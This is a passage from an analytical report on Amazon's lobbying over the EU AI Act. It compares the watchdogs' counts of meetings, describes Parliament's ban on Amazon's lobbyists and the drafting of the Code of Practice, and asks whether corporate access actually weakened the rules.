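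The second argument is legal certainty. In October 2021 a group of organisations that develop and use AI asked for it on behalf of "all AI actors", in a letter published by the Polish employers' association ZPP as *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021). Companies that know their duties in advance can divide the work by contract and set prices accordingly. But this is an argument for clear rules, which can also be strict. Delays can reduce certainty. The Omnibus moved an August 2026 deadline only weeks in advance, after some companies had presumably paid to prepare for it.

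Critics reply that this division shifts the burden from developers to users. Corporate Europe Observatory accused large technology companies of trying to "evade responsibility" by leaving compliance to "downstream deployers". It didn't single out AWS, but the objection applies to AWS's approach as well. Only the developer controls how a model is trained. If a recruitment tool rejects older applicants, the cause may be the training data, the customer's instructions or both, and the customer can investigate only its instructions. Filters and documentation help, but they don't let the customer repair the model.

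The principle that duties should follow control therefore supports giving duties to both developers and their customers, and the final Act broadly does this. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the main duties for that use. Unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the original provider must give that company the necessary information and technical help. Developers of GPAI models also have duties that apply whatever their customers do. Amazon publicly accepted a way of meeting those duties when it signed the Code of Practice, so it is hard to argue that the company now wants customers to carry the whole burden. It is unknown whether Amazon wanted that in 2023.

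## Whom did Amazon meet, and what do the watchdogs' reports show about its influence?

Amazon meets EU lawmakers regularly, but published counts leave out its meetings on AI in 2023, when the talks on general-purpose AI (GPAI) were most intense. Three watchdog reports give good evidence that large technology companies had far more access to policymakers than civil society groups did. The reports contain little about Amazon itself, and they give weaker evidence that this access changed the law.

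### Which meetings had to be public?

Each institution had its own disclosure rules during the negotiations. In the Commission, Commissioners, their private offices and the Directors-General who head its departments had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. This group numbered about 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*. Directors and heads of unit, who usually run the teams that draft a law, did not have to publish theirs.

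In Parliament, the duty to report meetings with lobbyists covered only rapporteurs, who steer a law through, and shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), Schyns (2023) found that some of them reported their meetings only after CEO contacted them, and that two never did. MEPs' assistants didn't have to report their meetings. One assistant said that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because assistants do the drafting.

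The Council's diplomats had no duty to declare meetings, and many national governments have no register that would reveal them. This is a large gap, because the Council postponed the hardest GPAI rules in 2022 and some of its members tried to block such rules in 2023. Companies did lobby there. Facebook told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the Act.

The rules have since become stricter. In September 2023 Parliament voted 505 to 93 to extend the duty to publish meetings to all MEPs, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*, although informal meetings are exempt. Since January 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has required all Commission managers, down to heads of unit, to publish their meetings. According to The Good Lobby, 1,500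 officials are now covered. They and the Commissioners must also publish minutes within two weeks, including the lobbyists' positions. These changes came too late for most of the work on the AI Act, but they cover the Digital Omnibus.

### Amazon's recorded meetings

Schyns analysed meetings that MEPs had reported by 16 January 2023, using data from Parltrack, a project that collects Parliament's public records. Google had the most meetings on AI, with 28. Amazon wasn't in the top ten, and the last four organisations there had nine meetings each, so Amazon probably had eight or fewer under its own name. The true number could be higher, because most MEPs didn't have to report their meetings and the data may list AWS separately.

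Corporate Europe Observatory found in *Byte by byte* that Google again had the most AI meetings with Commissioners and their private offices in 2023, with ten. Amazon therefore had no more than ten. The Observatory says that large technology companies took the top five places, but it names only Google.

Later counts of Amazon's meetings cover all subjects. Corporate Europe Observatory counted nine meetings with MEPs in January 2024. Kroet (2025), in *EU Parliament ban doesn't impact Amazon's meetings with lawmakers*, counted 66 over the following parliamentary year, using data from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. The Brussels Times reports Transparency International's figures for the Commission in *US tech giant Amazon accused of snubbing European Parliament again*.

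| Period | Whom Amazon met | Recorded meetings | Subjects counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2023 | MEPs | Probably eight or fewer | AI |
| 2023 | Commissioners and their private offices | Ten at most | AI |
| January 2024 | MEPs | 9 | All |
| June 2024–June 2025 | MEPs | 66, of which 10 with AWS | All |
| January–May 2025 | Commissioners and senior officials | 38 | All |

The 66 meetings were mostly about digital laws such as the AI Act and the digital euro, and about digital infrastructure and competitiveness. Kroet gives no separate number for AI. In one meeting on AI, the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss discussed copyright with Amazon and several other companies. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish MEP from the same group, had the most meetings with Amazon, two about small businesses and three about digital infrastructure.

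The records include the names of Amazon's staff for only two meetings. James Waterworth, its director of EU public policy, and a colleague discussed the company's development with the Luxembourg MEP Fernand Kartheiser, and a public policy manager met the Czech MEP Nikola Bartůšek about Amazon's activities in the EU and Czechia. The total is also a minimum, since 90 of the 720 MEPs declared no meetings with anyone.

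### The ban on Amazon's lobbyists

All 66 meetings took place while Amazon's lobbyists had no long-term access to Parliament. On 27 February 2024, Parliament decided to revoke 14 Amazon lobbyists' badges. It had done this to only one company before, the agrochemical producer Monsanto, in 2017.

The European Parliament revoked Amazon representatives' access badges because of a dispute over working conditions. Amazon declined to attend hearings of the employment committee in May 2021 and January 2024, and in December 2023 it told members that a visit to its German and Polish warehouses was "impossible", according to Brussels Signal's *EP bars lobbyists for Amazon despite US firm's €18 million influence budget* (2024). The committee wanted to ask about worker monitoring, which can involve AI, but the European Parliament's *14 long-term access badges for representatives of Amazon revoked* gives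 the repeated refusals as the reason and doesn't mention the AI Act.

The ban was narrower than its critics wanted. In LobbyControl's open letter, *Offener Brief für einen umfassenden und konsequenten Entzug der Hausausweise von Amazon*, campaign groups and unions also asked MEPs to refuse meetings with Amazon outside Parliament, but Parliament didn't require this. Amazon stayed in the Transparency Register, so its staff could still meet Commissioners and apply for visitor badges. MEPs listed 19 of the 66 meetings as taking place in Parliament, though some of these may have been online or with consultants. The Good Lobby's *Amazon lobbyists banned from the European Parliament* (2024) had predicted that the ban would not hamper the company's lobbying, and the meeting records mostly support this prediction.

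Amazon could regain its badges by attending a hearing, but it missed one on 26 June 2025 after the committee objected that the two vice-presidents Amazon had proposed to send were not senior enough. The committee then kept the ban and rejected a closed-door meeting in Washington between an Amazon executive and Parliament's president, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon's European Parliament lobbying ban extended*.

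Amazon attended a hearing on 28 January 2026. In March, Parliament's administration began to restore Amazon lobbyists' access badges on condition that MEPs could visit the company's warehouses, as Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026) reported.

Parliament ended the ban in May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026), and seven MEPs visited two warehouses in Germany and one in Poland in late October. Workers' representatives told them about surveillance, management by algorithm and rising productivity targets, while managers denied monitoring individual employees. The committee wants these findings to inform the Quality Jobs Act, a labour law that the Commission expects to propose on 15 December. That law will cover AI at work,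 so the dispute may after all affect the AI rules that apply to Amazon.

### What the watchdogs counted

CEO's two reports on the AI Act count meetings whose published descriptions mention AI. Schyns's report covers the years up to January 2023, and *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, covers 2023 up to October.

| Meetings on AI | Total | With industry and trade associations | With civil society |
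|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, up to January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | 130 (13%) |
| MEPs, 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

The imbalance is large, especially in the Commission, but "industry" here means business in general. The engineering companies Siemens and Bosch are in Schyns's top ten. Google, Microsoft and Meta together had 52 of the 1,012 meetings, or 5%. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had 18, second only to Google, and it and two digital rights groups in the top ten had 38 in total. Some businesses also wanted stricter rules for model developers. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign a letter against regulating general-purpose AI, because exempting the developers would leave small companies with the compliance work.

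CEO's better evidence is the lobby papers it obtained through freedom of information requests, many from the Swedish government. The papers in *Byte by byte* come from Google, Microsoft and Meta. In September 2023 Google asked governments to regulate only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the rules on testing models. Meta sent a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, laid out like the negotiators' working document.

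None of these papers is from Amazon, which the reports mention only in passing. Schyns gives SageMaker, an AWS service for building AI models, as a possible example of general-purpose AI, and notes that Amazon had a seat on an American government commission on AI. But Allied for Startups, which Amazon sponsors, signed the September 2022 letter in which BSA, a software industry association, opposed regulating general-purpose AI. Allied for Startups says its sponsors have no vote on its positions, so the signature is only weak evidence of what Amazon wanted.

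Besides the Anthropic deal, *Byte by byte* mentions Amazon's partnership with Stability AI, a British developer of image generators. It also cites an estimate by The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, that about ten providers, including Amazon, would fall into the strictest tier of rules then under discussion. Amazon therefore had a reason to lobby on that tier, but the estimate is not evidence that it did.

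### Drafting the Code of Practice

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl into the drafting of the voluntary Code of Practice, gives a somewhat clearer picture of Amazon's role. The Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code and let nearly 400 organisations take part. It also invited model providers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Amazon was one of 15 American companies on the reported list of invitees.

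Other participants had fewer chances to make their case. In the larger meetings they submitted questions in advance through an online tool, voted on one another's questions and could respond only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. Sources told CEO that the other participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them.

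A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with holding workshops only for model providers. The Commission could still have had a good reason for the workshops, since the providers knew most about how their models worked and would have to carry out the Code's measures. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

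The investigation also examined the three contractors that helped the Commission run the process, all of which had ties to Amazon. Sources said the contractors organised meetings and summarised written comments. The consultancy Wavestone is an AWS partner, and Accenture, which owns the second contractor, Intellera, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon. AWS is also a corporate member of the third, the think tank CEPS, whose corporate members pay €15,000–30,000 a year. Other model providers had similar ties to the contractors. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom CEO consulted, said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that CEO and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025.

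The lobby papers in this investigation come from Google, Microsoft, Meta and BusinessEurope. The investigation does not report whether Amazon attended the workshops or what the company said there.

### Did lobbying weaken the rules?

CEO claims that large technology companies "largely succeeded" in preventing much-needed requirements for foundation models. It wrote this before the final deal in December 2023, so the finished Act is a good test of the claim. The table compares some of the companies' requests with the finished Act.

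| Request | Company | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| No specific section on GPAI | Microsoft, 2022 | Refused: a whole chapter covers GPAI models |
| Rules only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Google, September 2023 | Refused: all providers have duties whatever the use, with exemptions for some open-source models |
| No separate tier for advanced models | Google, October 2023 | Refused: models with systemic risk have extra duties |
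| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google and Microsoft, 2023 | Mostly refused: providers must publish a summary of training content |
| No reference to independent experts | Microsoft, 2023 | Mostly granted: providers may test their own models |
| A focus on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft, 2023 | Mostly granted: providers document energy use but needn't assess wider environmental effects |

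The companies lost on the main question of whether the Act should regulate models at all, but did better on how strict the checks would be. They also disagreed with each other. In October 2023, Microsoft wanted rules only for the most capable models, while Google wanted negotiators to reject a special tier for them. Because their requests were so different, almost any compromise would have given one of the companies something it had asked for.

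CEO is right that the rules became weaker if the final Act is compared with Parliament's text of June 2023, which applied risk duties to every foundation model and not only to those with systemic risk. But the Act is much stricter than the Commission's original draft or the Council's version. In February 2023, Schyns thought strict obligations were "highly unlikely" and called this a victory for the technology companies. Parliament voted for strict obligations four months later.

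The timing of meetings is also ambiguous evidence of influence. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the busiest month that year, and Parliament later dropped the idea of treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk by default. CEO regards this as a sign that the lobbying worked. But the rapporteurs proposed the idea that same month, which would have drawn lobbyists whether or not they could change anything. Some MEPs also opposed it for their own reasons. Voss, for instance, said it would classify many harmless activities as high-risk.

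The most important alternative explanation is that France, Germany and Italy had reason to resist the rules even if no American company had lobbied them. In November 2023 they reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up that had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had raised $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs.

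CEO replies that the European start-ups have close American ties. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had invested in the company. This seems a weak reply, because Mistral competes with Google and Meta and had its own reasons to want lighter rules. The American government's involvement is better evidence of outside pressure. In August 2023 it suggested specific edits to the Act, including that the experts checking models need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act doesn't require independent experts, but Microsoft had asked for the same change, and it isn't clear whose request mattered more.

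### Why access isn't the same as influence

A meeting record shows that a company had a chance to make its case. It doesn't show whether the official agreed, already held the same view or heard a better argument from someone else. In Schyns's data, members of the centre-right and liberal groups held 61% of the industry meetings, and those groups also proposed lighter duties for GPAI developers. The meetings may have changed their minds, but lobbyists also tend to visit people who are likely to listen, so the companies may have gone to politicians who already agreed with them.

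Spending has the same limitation, because it measures effort. A company may spend most on a law when it is losing.

The watchdogs' best answer to critics who ask for evidence is that the trilogues were secret, so a company could have changed the text without leaving a public trace. The documents that did emerge suggest unusually good access. Microsoft's position on the new tiers, which it sent to governments, was dated 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering them. Few civil society groups could have learned of the plan or responded to it so quickly.

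Corporate Europe Observatory's strongest evidence of influence comes from the Code of Practice, where companies requested specific changes before they were made. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The same draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other companies' datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The companies had leverage because the Code was voluntary and would have achieved little without their signatures.

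Even here there are other possible causes. The companies argued that the earlier drafts went beyond the Act, and the drafters may have agreed on legal grounds. The Commission was also trying to cut regulation, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". But she made this promise a week after criticism from Meta and Google, so lobbying may have contributed to it too. The companies probably influenced the third draft, though it's hard to say how much.

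This case doesn't extend to Amazon without further evidence. Amazon benefited from any softening of the Code, but it would have benefited equally if Google and Microsoft had done all the lobbying. A paper or meeting minutes in which Amazon asked for one of these changes would be much better evidence. Minutes should be easier to find for the Digital Omnibus than for the original Act, because Commission managers have had to publish them since January 2025.
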